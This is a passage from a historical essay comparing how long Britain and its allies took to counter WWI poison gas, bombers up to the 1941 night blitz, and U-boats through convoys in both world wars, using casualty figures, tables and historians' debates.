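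The British relied on surprise with the Livens projector, a simple tube that soldiers buried at a 45-degree angle and fired electrically. Each tube threw a drum holding about 15 kilograms of gas as far as 1,550 metres. The British fired 2,340 of them at once at the opening of the battle of Arras in April 1917.

Gas released from cylinders took time to drift across and often gave some warning, but the projectors put a very dense cloud around the enemy within seconds. In July 1917 the German 111th Division reported heavy losses because its men usually put their masks on too late. British soldiers had to be able to fit their respirators in under six seconds.

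In 1917 German chemists introduced arsenic compounds, known as Blue Cross from the marking on the shells, which spread as a fine irritant dust. The dust was supposed to get through a mask's filter and make a soldier sneeze so violently that he took the mask off and breathed in the lethal gas fired with it. The small box respirator kept the dust out when the Germans used Blue Cross on a large scale in March 1918, but British troops had to wear their masks for hours and tired quickly.

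Mustard gas was far more successful because it could injure soldiers without getting through their masks. It is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly, soaks through clothing and blisters the skin. Victims notice little at first, and the pain and swelling begin hours later. The Germans built up a large stock before first using it on the night of 12–13 July 1917, then fired more than a million mustard gas shells in ten days.

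In the first three weeks of mustard gas attacks, the British had 14,276 gas casualties, more than in all the earlier gas attacks of the war. The respirator protected a man's lungs and eyes if he put it on in time, but liquid mustard stayed on the ground for days and got into dugouts on people's clothes. Soldiers spread bleaching powder on contaminated earth, which helped a little. No army found a practical way to protect all its soldiers' skin before the war ended.

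### The same weapon in Russia

The Germans first released chlorine against the Russians on 31 May 1915, again near Bolimów, from about 12,000 cylinders along 12 kilometres of front. By the standard Russian figures, the gas injured 9,038 men, of whom 1,183 died, while gunfire caused only 108 casualties in the same units. Postnikov (2020), in *New Data on the First Gas-Balloon Attacks on the Eastern Front*, compared these figures with army medical records and found that they agreed closely.

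Some German histories put the dead at 6,000. Zalewska (2021), in *Countless and Uncountable (?) Victims of Chemical Weapons, May 1915*, considers that number greatly exaggerated but doubts anyone can establish an exact one. The surviving Russians fired so heavily that the German commanders thought the gas had failed and called off the assault.

Russian soldiers had protective pads within a week, but on 12 June the Germans gassed another 2,285 men on a front of only three kilometres. A soldier from a neighbouring regiment wrote that the men there all had pads, but knew what had happened on 31 May and panicked. Postnikov also blames the lack of reliable protection against the gas. Another regiment put its masks on in time that day and had only two men gassed, although the cloud had thinned by the time it reached them.

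Up to that point Russia was only slightly behind Britain, whose troops had also relied on pads in May. But Britain had equipped its whole army in France with helmets by early July, while Russia continued to suffer heavy losses. The chemist Vladimir Ipatieff, who ran Russia's wartime chemical committee, described a corrupt and incompetent bureaucracy that delayed the production of effective masks, as well as poor transport and lapses in gas discipline. Russia had more trouble deploying protection than devising it. It had suggested hexamine to the British and developed its own charcoal mask, the Zelinsky-Kumant, which reached soldiers during 1916.

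Zalewska cites an estimate of 65,000 Russian gas casualties for 1915 and 1916. Slow mask production was one cause, and the Russians' shorter time to prepare was probably another. The Germans moved their gas troops east when the wind in Flanders became unfavorable, and made at least ten cylinder attacks on the Russians over the next eighteen months.

The table sets the British and Russian dates side by side.

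| Gas and army | First effective use | First answer | Better protection in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, British Empire forces | 22 April 1915 | Wet cloths, after 2 days | Hypo helmet, after 11 weeks |
| Phosgene, British Empire forces | 19 December 1915 | P helmet, the month before | Small box respirator, after about 13 months |
| Mustard gas, British Empire forces | 12 July 1917 | Existing respirator, for lungs and eyes only | None for the skin by the Armistice, 16 months later |
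| Chlorine, Russian army | 31 May 1915 | Pads, within a week | Charcoal mask, during 1916 |

### Whether gas failed

Historians disagree about whether the mask defeated gas, mostly because they expect different things of the weapon. L. F. Haber, an economic historian and Fritz Haber's son, judged gas a failure. He accepted that it had some local successes, such as contributing to the Italian defeat at Caporetto in 1917. But it did not break the trench deadlock at Ypres or afterwards, and respirators took away much of its effect. He credited the tank, the aircraft and the light machine gun, rather than gas, with changing the fighting of 1918.

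Edward Spiers, a historian of chemical warfare, thinks it is unfair to judge gas by whether it won the war, since no other new weapon did either. The British sent 414 tanks into battle at Amiens on 8 August 1918 and had six fit to continue four days later. He counts gas as a success if it wore the enemy down. It forced men to fight in masks, interrupted artillery fire and filled hospitals. He also points out that armies kept using more of it. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition and a quarter of British.

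The growing use of gas shows that generals believed it was effective, but it is weaker evidence of what gas achieved. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the British gas troops, had no information about the results of more than half of their attacks. Cook cites an estimate that wearing a respirator halved a soldier's fighting efficiency, which would support Spiers if it is roughly right.

The hospital figures are more useful, and they support both historians. British casualty clearing stations admitted 160,970 gas cases between July 1917 and November 1918, of whom 1,859 died, or just over 1 per cent. In the cloud attack of April 1916, 27 per cent of the casualties had died. The figures are not strictly comparable, since mustard gas caused 77 per cent of the later cases and kills a much smaller share of its victims than phosgene. Still, by 1918 gas was unlikely to kill a trained British soldier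 with a sound respirator, so the vulnerability window had largely closed for deaths. It remained open for casualties, because mustard gas was still putting tens of thousands of men out of action when the war ended.

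## The bomber and radar-directed air defence, 1917–1941

Britain had a working defence against daylight bombers more than a year before Germany attacked in strength in the summer of 1940, whereas British troops had no masks when the first chlorine cloud reached them. The system combined radar, telephones and fighters under central control. It failed at night, and a usable defence against night bombing took about seven months more.

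### The Gotha raids and Ashmore's system

On 13 June 1917, large German Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight, killing 162 people and injuring 432. *'Despised and Neglected'?*, by Group Captain Alexander, describes the government's quick response. A committee began work on 11 July and recommended eight days later that one commander should control both guns and fighters. By 31 July, Edward Ashmore, a general who was both a gunner and a pilot, had the job.

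Ashmore put a belt of anti-aircraft guns 25 miles east of London, with a zone for fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines from ground observers. The defences turned back two raids in August, and the Gothas switched to night raids. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Gothas Over London*, Ashmore had an operations room by late September. Observers telephoned their sightings to it, and women used croupier's rakes to push counters representing enemy aircraft across a huge map of south-east England.

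On 19 May 1918 the defences shot down six Gothas, and the raids on London stopped. That suggests the defenders took eleven months to counter the bomber, but the control network may have contributed little. The official historian Collier writes in *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957) that fully centralised control came in only after the raids had ended. Without it, the defences had brought down about one in twenty of the aircraft that came within reach.

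Britain then dismantled nearly all of this. By the end of 1920 London had no guns or searchlights in position, and no fighter squadron had the specific task of defending the country.

### How faster bombers used up the warning

The government began to rebuild the air defences in 1922, mainly because France had a much larger air force. The new plan kept Ashmore's layout. Fighters would wait on the ground, because constant patrols would have taken far more aircraft. They would fight in a zone 15 miles deep around London. Alexander explains that the planners left 35 miles between the coast and this zone to give fighters time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet after observers reported the bombers.

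A Gotha-era bomber flying at about 90 miles an hour took 23 minutes to cross those 35 miles. By the early 1930s, Collier writes, bombers were twice as fast, which cut the time to just under 12 minutes. Fighters climbed faster too. The Sopwith Snipe of 1918 took more than ten minutes to reach 10,000 feet, while the Hawker Fury of 1931 reached 20,000 feet in under eight. But if the report and the take-off took another five minutes, even a Fury needed about 13 minutes, and the bombers would enter the zone before the Fury was high enough to attack them.

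The RAF tried to gain warning time with sound mirrors, concrete structures up to 200 feet long that collected the noise of distant engines. They did badly in trials. Sound also takes over a minute to travel 15 miles, and in that time a bomber at 180 miles an hour flies about three and a half miles closer.

The table shows how much warning the defenders had in each case. It uses rounded speeds, an assumed range of 15 miles out to sea for a sound mirror detecting a bomber, and a range of 100 miles for the radar of 1940.

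| Source of warning | Bomber's speed (mph) | Minutes until it reached the coast | Minutes until it reached the fighting zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers on the coast, 1918 | 90 | 0 | 23 |
| Observers on the coast, early 1930s | 180 | 0 | 12 |
| Sound mirror, early 1930s | 180 | 4 | 15 |
| Radar, 1940 | 200 | 30 | 40 |

With a mirror working well, a fighter that needed 13 minutes would have had about two minutes to spare over London, but it could not have protected a port or an airfield on the coast. To meet a bomber at the coast, the defenders had to detect it 13 minutes before it got there. For a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour, that meant detecting it 43 miles from the coast.

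### What Baldwin meant

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior member of the government, told the House of Commons that "The bomber will always get through". He argued in *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932) that bombers would be hard to find in the sky. They would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders would have to divide the air around a town into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. Up to 20,000 feet, the air above a district only five miles square has a volume of almost 100 cubic miles. If cloud filled it, fighter pilots would have little chance of finding a bomber. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's.

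Alexander calls Baldwin's speech disingenuous. In the RAF's 1931 exercises, fighters had intercepted 83 per cent of the daylight raids on London and 46 per cent of the night raids, so Baldwin should have said that some bombers would always get through. He wanted to reinvigorate the disarmament talks at Geneva, which may explain the exaggeration. Collier thinks Baldwin's claim was reasonable, because without earlier warning the fighters would have had to patrol constantly and would soon have worn out.

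Collier has the better argument about the years ahead. An exercise can show that fighters found a raid but not that they would have shot much of it down, and bombers were still getting faster.

### From Daventry to Chain Home

According to the Royal Society's *Tracking radar* (2019), the Air Ministry set up a committee in 1934 under the scientist Henry Tizard to investigate Britain's air defences. Shortly before the committee first met in January 1935, an Air Ministry official asked Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt replied that they could not, but that they might locate the aircraft. He was already measuring the height of a layer of the upper atmosphere by timing the echoes of radio pulses.

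The same method gives an aircraft's distance. If an echo returns after a time *t*, the aircraft is *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 100 miles away returns in about a thousandth of a second.

Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran RAF research, asked for proof that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to detect. On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver about six miles from the radio station at Daventry, and a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the station's beam at 6,000 feet. One run was disappointing, but the other three gave clear echoes at up to eight miles. Daventry transmitted continuously, not in pulses, so the test could not measure distance. By July a new experimental station on the Suffolk coast was tracking an aircraft out to 25 miles and picking up others at 35 or 40.

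Finding a workable method had taken about five months, but deploying it took nearly four years. The government approved the first five stations in 1935, but their tall masts were slow to put up, and by the summer of 1937 only one station worked satisfactorily. The Air Ministry still decided to order the whole chain of about twenty, because otherwise the chain could not be ready before the spring of 1940. According to DeGering's *Radar Contact*, the stations, known as Chain Home, began a constant watch of the east coast in April 1939 and eventually had a range of 120 miles.

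All this was secret. In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether any improvement had made his 1932 statement untrue. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that "valuable progress has been made" and that he could not disclose it.

### From echoes to interceptions

Radar could locate a bomber, but the defenders still had to work out where to send the fighter. The RAF began interception trials at Tizard's suggestion in 1936 at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. If the two aircraft fly at the same speed, the controller imagines a straight line between them and gives the fighter a course at the same angle to that line as the bomber's. The two courses then form the equal sides of a triangle, and the aircraft meet at its tip. A faster fighter gets there first and can wait. According to Alexander, the station commander at Biggin Hill found that controllers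 could judge such courses by eye. According to Purbeck Radar, a local history site, the results convinced Tizard that interception would work against mass raids by day but not at night.

The controllers also needed reliable positions, and a single radar station could not supply them. Neighbouring stations often detected the same raid but reported different positions for it. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group to deal with this, which led to the filter room that Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes.

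By 1940, operators at each radar station measured a raid's distance, bearing and height, estimated how many aircraft it contained, and telephoned the figures to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London. Staff there worked out which reports belonged to the same raid and combined them into a single track. They passed the track simultaneously to the operations rooms of the command, its four regional groups and the sectors within each group. In every room, plotters moved markers across a map with croupier's rakes, as they had in Ashmore's. Chain Home faced out to sea, so the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed raids once they had crossed the coast.

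The group controller chose which squadrons to send. The sector controller then directed the pilots by radio, giving them a course and height, until they saw the enemy. Direction-finding stations located the fighters from the fighters' radio transmissions, so the sector's map showed both sides.

Without this organisation, radar would probably have failed. A bomber at 200 miles an hour covers more than three miles a minute, so a position reported four minutes ago is wrong by about 13 miles. DeGering quotes an RAF review of the 1937 exercise which found that a sector needed a new position for each raid every minute. With unfiltered reports, controllers would have mistaken one raid for several, or sent fighters to where the bombers had been. Fighter Command had only about 600 Hurricanes and Spitfires, too few to withstand many such mistakes.

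The system still made mistakes. On 15 August 1940, inexperienced operators in the north estimated a raid at 30 aircraft when it had more than 100. The first pilots to see it reported the true size, and the group controller sent every squadron he could.

### The daylight battle

On 15 September 1940 Germany sent more than 230 bombers against London and the south coast, and its fighters made some 700 flights. Collier, using German administrative records rather than British claims, puts German losses in those 24 hours at 60 aircraft. Fighter Command lost 26. From 7 to 30 September Germany lost 433 aircraft and Fighter Command lost 242.

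The Germans lost aircraft on about 6 per cent of their sorties on 15 September 1940. An air force that loses 6 per cent of its aircraft on every raid has little more than half of them left after ten raids, unless it can replace them. Baldwin was literally right that the bomber would always get through, as more than 300 bombers set out for London on 7 September and started great fires in the docks. The defence worked by inflicting losses too heavy for such raids to continue.

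Radar was only one reason Fighter Command survived. British factories were producing 50% more aircraft than German ones, and German fighters had too little fuel to escort bombers far beyond the coast. DeGering also thinks Germany might have grounded the RAF in the south-east if it had kept bombing airfields instead of switching to aircraft factories. But Fighter Command could hardly have lasted until September if, without radar, its squadrons had had to patrol all day in case of a raid.

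### The failure at night

The bombers then came mostly after dark. From 7 September to 13 November 1940, an average of 163 aircraft a night attacked London, and the defences did them little harm. On the night of 14 November, 449 bombers guided by radio beams reached Coventry and killed about 554 people. Fighter Command flew 125 sorties that night in good weather and bright moonlight. Its crews saw seven enemy aircraft, and two crews opened fire, but they shot nothing down.

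By day a controller only had to bring a squadron within a few miles of a raid, because the pilots could then find it by sight. At night a pilot could pass a few hundred yards from a bomber without noticing it. Chain Home and the map tables were not nearly precise enough to guide him closer than that, and the Observer Corps could not follow aircraft well in the dark.

Scientists had foreseen the problem. The IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) says that Watson-Watt's team began work in 1936 on a radar set small enough for a fighter to carry. A Blenheim fighter using one destroyed a German bomber near Brighton in late July 1940, according to Weapons and Warfare. But the set worked over only a few miles, so a controller on the ground still had to guide the fighter close behind its target.

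Ground-controlled interception solved this with a rotating aerial and a round, map-like screen that showed the bomber and the fighter as points of light. The controller watched the screen and talked directly to the pilot, with no filter room or plotting table in between. Once the fighter was close enough, its own radar operator took over and guided the pilot until he could see the bomber.

In the meantime Fighter Command tried makeshift methods. It had bombers patrol over Birmingham in layers 500 feet apart, but they were too slow to catch the German aircraft. In late December it released some 900 balloons carrying explosives into the path of a raid. About a third were defective, and there is no evidence the rest hit anything.

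The first six ground-control sets arrived around the end of 1940, and Collier counts eleven stations by the end of April 1941. DeGering counts twelve by January, but he seems to include coastal radars of a different kind. Shortages of aircraft and pilots were just as serious. Deliveries of the Beaufighter, the faster aircraft replacing the Blenheim, were disappointing, and in early February the seven squadrons of radar-equipped fighters had 87 pilots, about half the number they needed.

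Fighter Command credited its night fighters with destroying 3 German aircraft in January 1941, 4 in February, 22 in March, 48 in April and 96 in May. Collier also gives a total of 29 for the first three months. Crews made 44 radar contacts in January, 25 in February and 95 in March. In April the radar-equipped squadrons fought 55 engagements, and the crews had found the enemy by radar in all but five.

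The claims are somewhat too high. Guns and fighters together claimed nearly 90 bombers at night in April, but Germany lost 75 over or near Britain that month from all causes. Better weather and more frequent raids also gave the crews more chances. Even so, the claims rose too steeply for luck to explain, and the radar contacts show that most of the rise came from radar.

It is harder to say that the night fighters ended the bombing. The last three big raids on London were the heaviest that any British city had suffered, and the offensive stopped in mid-May because Germany was moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. The evidence that night defence worked is better for early 1944, when Germany tried a smaller night offensive and lost aircraft on between 5 and 10 per cent of its sorties each month. By then, at least, Germany's loss rate at night was about the same as its loss rate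 by day in September 1940.

### Anticipation or late reaction

The lag depends heavily on the starting date. The table counts the night defence as effective from April 1941.

| Clock starts at | Until Chain Home's constant watch, April 1939 | Until effective night interception, April 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Gotha raid on London, June 1917 | nearly 22 years | nearly 24 years |
| Baldwin's speech, November 1932 | about 6½ years | about 8½ years |
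| Night offensive on London, September 1940 | already in service | about 7 months |

The daylight defence was ready when the first heavy attacks came, unlike in any earlier case, but it had been slow to develop after the first warning. Governments postponed the expansion of the air force three times, beginning in 1925, and in 1932 the part-time army units that were to operate the guns and searchlights had only about a third of the men they would need in war.

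Scholars disagree about who deserves credit for Britain's air defence. Barry Posen, a political scientist, argues that the RAF preferred bombers and that civilian ministers forced a defensive strategy on it from 1934. Stephen Rosen thinks that RAF leaders had supported air defence since 1923, and the historian John Ferris calls the Battle of Britain a walk-over because of that long preparation. Alexander sides with Rosen and Ferris. The evidence supports them on the control system, which the RAF had rehearsed for more than a decade, but less so on detection, because the RAF was still relying on sound when civilian scientists offered it radar.

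The delay in countering night bombers was partly a choice. Britain had too few trained researchers to develop every use of radar at once, so the scientists put the long-range stations first. Collier is sure that the opposite choice would have lost the Battle of Britain. That seems right, since Germany could hardly have invaded without control of the air by day.

Interwar governments overestimated what bombing could do. In 1922 the former prime minister Arthur Balfour warned that 75 tons of bombs a day, kept up indefinitely, would make London uninhabitable. In the autumn of 1940 London took an average of about 200 tons of high explosive a night for more than two months, and most people stayed. Baldwin had expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombing killed 51,509 civilians in Britain during the whole war, a terrible number but far short of what he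 had feared. The comparison is not quite fair to either man, because London in 1940 had shelters, and its guns and fighters kept most of the bombers away by day.

The exaggerated fear also helped to fund the defence. In 1934 the Cabinet cut the armed forces' proposed rearmament programme by 30 per cent but nearly doubled the RAF's share of the money, largely to calm public alarm about bombing. Bombers were still to make up more than half of the enlarged home force. Ministers gave fighters priority only at the end of 1937, after deciding that Britain could not afford to match Germany's air force.

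## Submarines and the convoy, 1917 and 1939–1943

The best counter to the submarine was the convoy, a group of merchant ships that sail together under the protection of warships. The English had used convoys in the Channel in 1513, but the Royal Navy took almost three months to adopt them for ocean trade after Germany began its all-out submarine campaign in February 1917. The US Navy took about four months to start them along its own coast in 1942. By then German crews had learned to attack convoys in packs, and the Allies did not defeat the packs until May 1943.

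### The losses of 1917

On 1 February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its U-boats sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. In *Naval Operations, Volume 5*, the British official historian Newbolt (1931) counted 124 losses in the Atlantic, the Channel and the Bay of Biscay in January, 166 in February and 211 in March. Near the Fastnet Rock, where many ships from America approached southern Ireland, losses rose from 5 in January to 54 in April. Worldwide losses peaked in April, when U-boats sank 226 ships of more than 500 tons.

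From April to June 1917, Britain alone lost an average of 438,000 tons of shipping a month. Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, warned on 27 April that the country would lose the war by starvation unless the government changed its policy.

Most ships at that time sailed alone, along routes that warships patrolled. The Admiralty changed the routes often, but a U-boat captain who found a new route could wait there for ships to come by one at a time.

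### The Admiralty's objections

An Admiralty pamphlet of January 1917 advised against convoys on the grounds that a large group of ships would make a better target, because a submarine could stay at a distance and fire into the middle of it. But by the end of September 1917, U-boats had attacked nearly twenty ocean convoys. They usually sank one ship, and never more than two from a convoy that had formed up.

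Naval officers also doubted that merchant crews could keep formation, and experienced merchant captains told Jellicoe at a meeting that it was impossible. Their best officers had joined the navy, and their engine rooms could not make small changes of speed. The worry was reasonable, but a trial soon dispelled it. Sixteen steamers left Gibraltar in three columns on 10 May 1917 and reached England without loss, keeping station fairly well. Twelve more left Hampton Roads, in Virginia, on 24 May. Two were too slow and went to Halifax, but the other ten zigzagged together through the danger zone and arrived safely.

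The shortage of escorts was a more serious problem. Admiral Duff, who ran the Admiralty's anti-submarine division, believed that a convoy needed almost as many escorts as merchant ships, and early in 1917 the navy could spare only about twenty destroyers fit for the outer Atlantic. But coal ships had been crossing to France in groups since 7 February, at French request, with fewer than thirty armed trawlers to protect them all. Between March and May they made 4,016 crossings and lost nine ships, about one for every 450 crossings.

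The Admiralty called the coal ships' crossings "controlled sailings". Waters (1996), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, thinks this label kept the Admiralty from seeing that it was already running convoys. Waters was a naval staff historian and a fierce advocate of convoys, but the coal ships were plainly a convoy in all but name. Their success was weaker evidence that convoys would work in the Atlantic, because the coal ships could make most of the crossing in one night, while an ocean convoy would spend at least two days and nights in the danger zone.

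Critics were right that convoys wasted time. Ships had to wait for a convoy to assemble and then travel at the speed of the slowest ship, and they all reached port together. US Navy analysts, in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, later calculated that American coastal convoys in June 1943 carried only 69 per cent of the cargo that the same ships could have carried sailing alone. But Maurice Hankey, the War Cabinet's secretary, pointed out in February 1917 that ships sailing alone also lost time to detours and closed ports.

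The last objection, a diplomatic one, was that the United States could refuse to let the British assemble convoys in its ports while it was neutral. That objection ended when the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April.

### The misleading count

A misleading statistic made the escort problem look worse than it was. Each week the Admiralty published the number of ships entering and leaving British ports, about 2,500 in each direction. To discourage the enemy, it included every call by coasters and short-sea traders of 300 tons or more. Commander Reginald Henderson, using Ministry of Shipping figures, found that only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, and about as many left.

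The number of sailings determined how many escorts the convoys would need. Roughly calculated, with twenty ships in each convoy, 2,500 sailings a week in each direction would have required 250 convoys a week, while 140 in each direction required only 14. If each convoy had six escorts and each group of escorts handled one convoy a week, the higher figure would have required 1,500 escorts and the lower one 84. The committee that planned the system in June 1917 asked for 84.

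On 18 April 1917, an MP who suspected that the published total was misleading asked how many of the sailings were transatlantic and how many only crossed the Channel. The Admiralty's spokesman replied that dividing up the figures would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1917).

Duff recommended a general system of convoys on 26 April, and Jellicoe approved it the next day. Duff's reasons were the rising losses, the safety of the coal ships and the American entry into the war. Newbolt thinks the corrected count helped "in some degree".

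Waters credits the prime minister, David Lloyd George, with forcing convoys on a resentful Admiralty. Lloyd George did not visit the Admiralty until 30 April, after Jellicoe had agreed to convoys. But the War Cabinet had arranged the visit on 25 April, the day before Duff wrote his recommendation, so political pressure probably hastened the decision even if it did not cause it.

On 1 May 1917 the Admiralty told Washington of its decision and asked for American ocean escorts. The US Navy Department was sceptical too. It thought armed ships were safer alone, and that any convoys should have no more than four ships.

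### What the first convoys achieved

Regular homeward convoys began in July 1917 and outward ones in August. By November, Waters writes, 90 per cent of ocean-going ships sailed in convoy. Of the 2,095 ships that had sailed in ocean convoys by the end of September, U-boats had sunk 20, or about 1 per cent, eight of them after leaving their convoys. British losses from all causes in the war at sea fell to 196,000 tons in September, less than half the spring average.

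Shipping losses fell even though Germany kept up its U-boat campaign. The number of U-boats at work in the Channel and the Atlantic rose from 47 in July to 53 in September, and Germany could replace those it lost. Near the Fastnet, losses dropped from 54 in April to 2 in September. But some of the danger had only moved. In St George's Channel, between Ireland and Wales, losses rose from 1 in July to 17 in September, as U-boat captains looked for ships closer to shore.

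During the unrestricted campaign, U-boats in home waters sank 257 of the 83,958 ships that sailed under escort, and about 1,500 ships that sailed alone. New ships began to outnumber losses in March 1918. If losses became tolerable then, the vulnerability window lasted thirteen months, even though convoys required no new technology.

### Why grouping ships protects them

Convoys protected ships mainly by making them hard to find. A lookout on a U-boat could see a group of thirty ships from only slightly farther away than a single ship, so thirty ships sailing separately could be seen from a much larger area of sea than a convoy could. Smoke, visible up to 40 miles away, reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

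The American analysts estimated that the distance at which a submarine detected a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships. A submarine could detect a convoy of 64 ships four times as far away as one ship. But submarines would have one target to find instead of 64, so they would make 4/64, or one-sixteenth, as many contacts as if the ships sailed separately. For the more typical convoy of 30 ships, they would make about one-tenth as many.

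The analysts thought escorts would halve the chance that a U-boat that found a convoy could attack it. Once in position, the U-boat would sink about twice as many ships as in an attack on a lone ship, because a torpedo that missed one target might hit another. These two effects would cancel out, so a ship in convoy should run about one-tenth of the risk of a ship alone. The measured difference was smaller. Early in 1942, monthly losses in the US Navy's area of responsibility were 4 per cent for ships in convoy and 20 per cent for ships alone. The analysts suggested that convoys might have done less well than expected because U-boats called in other U-boats.

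Convoys also brought the attackers to the escorts, which otherwise had to search a huge area of sea. This advantage took longer to appear. By September 1917 the Admiralty could not definitely credit a convoy escort with sinking any U-boats. Waters found that in the Second World War, aircraft escorting convoys sank more U-boats per flying hour than aircraft sent to hunt for them.

### Blackett and the size of convoys

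Larger convoys were safer still, as the physicist Patrick Blackett showed in a report during the Second World War. He headed the Royal Navy's operational research, the scientific study of how to use forces and equipment. According to the Naval Submarine League, he noticed in the statistics that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size. Another analyst later explained this geometrically.

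If ships keep the same spacing, a convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose a navy combines two convoys of 30 ships, each with 6 escorts, into one convoy of 60 ships with 12 escorts. The new perimeter is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as that of each original convoy, but twice as many escorts guard it, so each escort has to watch a stretch 29 per cent shorter.

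If a U-boat's chance of slipping between the escorts is proportional to the length of that stretch, the chance also falls by 29 per cent. A U-boat that does get in sinks about as many ships as before, because its torpedoes and time are limited. The same number of attacks would therefore sink 29 per cent fewer ships. The U-boats would also have one convoy to find instead of two. If that halved the number of attacks, losses would fall by about 65 per cent in total.

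The American analysts tested the effect of convoy size using 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column of the table is calculated as if the average convoy in each size range were at the middle of that range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
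| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so their perimeters were more thinly guarded, but they lost no more ships than the small convoys did.

Waters argues that the navy could have known this much earlier. In 1918, Atlantic convoys averaged 15 ships and Mediterranean convoys 7.5, and the Mediterranean loss rate was exactly double the Atlantic rate. The records were in the basement of the building where, as he understood it, Blackett's team had worked, and he thinks checking them would have settled the matter in hours. That is too optimistic, since the two seas differed in more than convoy size, but the figures would have shown the scientists what to look for.

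The perimeter argument works only if U-boats try to get inside the convoy. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines an alternative that the Admiralty had feared since September 1940, in which U-boats stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes at the convoy as a whole. A convoy four times as large would be twice as deep, so a torpedo crossing it would be about twice as likely to hit a ship. In the paper's simulation of an attack on convoy SC 107, this tactic sank 1.81 ships for each U-boat present, compared with 1.07 in the real attack in November 1942. German commanders never adopted it because they preferred to approach a chosen ship, partly because their navy celebrated captains who did so.

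### Why convoys were not enough after 1939

Britain started convoys as soon as war broke out in 1939, but it had only about 220 vessels with Asdic, an early form of sonar. In 1918 the Allies had used more than 3,000 vessels against submarines. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Germany also began with few submarines, only 22 of its 57 being suited to the Atlantic. As the number of submarines grew, the escorts could not cover the whole crossing. In April 1941 U-boats began attacking convoy SC 26 before its anti-submarine escort had arrived, and sank ten ships.

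Asdic detected only submerged submarines less than a mile away. German captains therefore attacked on the surface at night, when a U-boat was fast and hard to see. They had increasingly done the same in 1918, but the Treasury had cut the Admiralty's historical section before it could write up the campaign. Waters says the British took a year to recognise the tactic.

From late 1940 Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, used packs of submarines to find convoys in the open ocean. He spread them in a line across a convoy's likely path. The first to sight the convoy reported it by radio and followed it while the others gathered. American analysts estimated that a pack of ten would cancel the whole benefit of grouping the ships if all ten reached the convoy.

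Aircraft could break up a pack by forcing the U-boats to dive, because most convoys could outrun a submerged U-boat. But for years few aircraft could reach the middle of the Atlantic, which the Allies called the air gap. Between August and December 1942, U-boats in contact with a North Atlantic convoy torpedoed an average of 0.60 ships a day when the convoy had air cover and 1.75 when it did not. The packs were similar in size in both cases, so the aircraft probably accounted for most of the difference.

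Codebreaking helped both sides. When British codebreakers could read the U-boats' radio messages, the Admiralty could steer convoys around the packs. In February 1942 the Germans added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines that enciphered these messages, and the British could not read them again until December. Meanwhile the Germans were reading the cipher that the Allies used for convoys. An American study, *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications*, estimated that reading this cipher doubled the rate at which U-boats found convoys.

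Convoys still worked. From August 1942 to January 1943, with 80 to 110 U-boats in the North Atlantic, more than half of the main transatlantic convoys crossed without a U-boat sighting them. The main convoys together lost 117 of 3,647 ships, about 3 per cent.

### The American coast, 1942

U-boats reached the east coast of the United States in January 1942 and found merchant ships sailing alone, often in front of brightly lit towns. The US Navy did not begin regular coastal convoys until mid-May. The Americans already knew how to run convoys, since they had helped run those of 1917 and 1918 and had been escorting ships in the Atlantic since September 1941.

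The US Navy under Admiral Ernest King had too few escorts, because its destroyers were also protecting troopships and transatlantic convoys and fighting Japan in the Pacific. King and his staff believed that a weakly escorted convoy was worse than no convoy, because it gathered the targets together without protecting them adequately.

Historians still disagree about how far this excuses King. Michael Gannon, in *Operation Drumbeat* (1990), argued that King had destroyers in Atlantic ports when the first U-boats arrived and failed to use them. Clay Blair, in his history of the U-boat war, defended King as a supporter of convoys who lacked the ships to run them. Eliot Cohen and John Gooch put more of the blame on organisation, since the US Navy had no equivalent of the British centre that combined intelligence with convoy control.

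The American analysts' figures partly support King's view of weak escorts. In North Atlantic pack attacks during 1941 and 1942, each U-boat sank an average of 0.88 ships when a convoy had one to four escorts and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. But a convoy with hardly any escort would still have been harder to find than thirty ships sailing separately. This benefit was probably smaller near the coast, where U-boat captains knew which headlands the ships had to pass.

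The effect on cargo deliveries also depends on how far ahead one looks. Using the loss rates of early 1942, the analysts calculated that ships sailing alone would deliver more each month than ships in convoy for about three months, because they wasted less time. Their total deliveries would stay ahead for six or seven months. A four-month delay in starting convoys might therefore have reduced deliveries only slightly by May. But the sunken ships could carry nothing for the rest of the war, and the calculation does not account for their crews.

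Once the coastal convoys were running, most of the U-boats moved south to the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, where ships still sailed alone. The Americans then had to extend the convoys to those waters.

### Radar and the receivers that detected it

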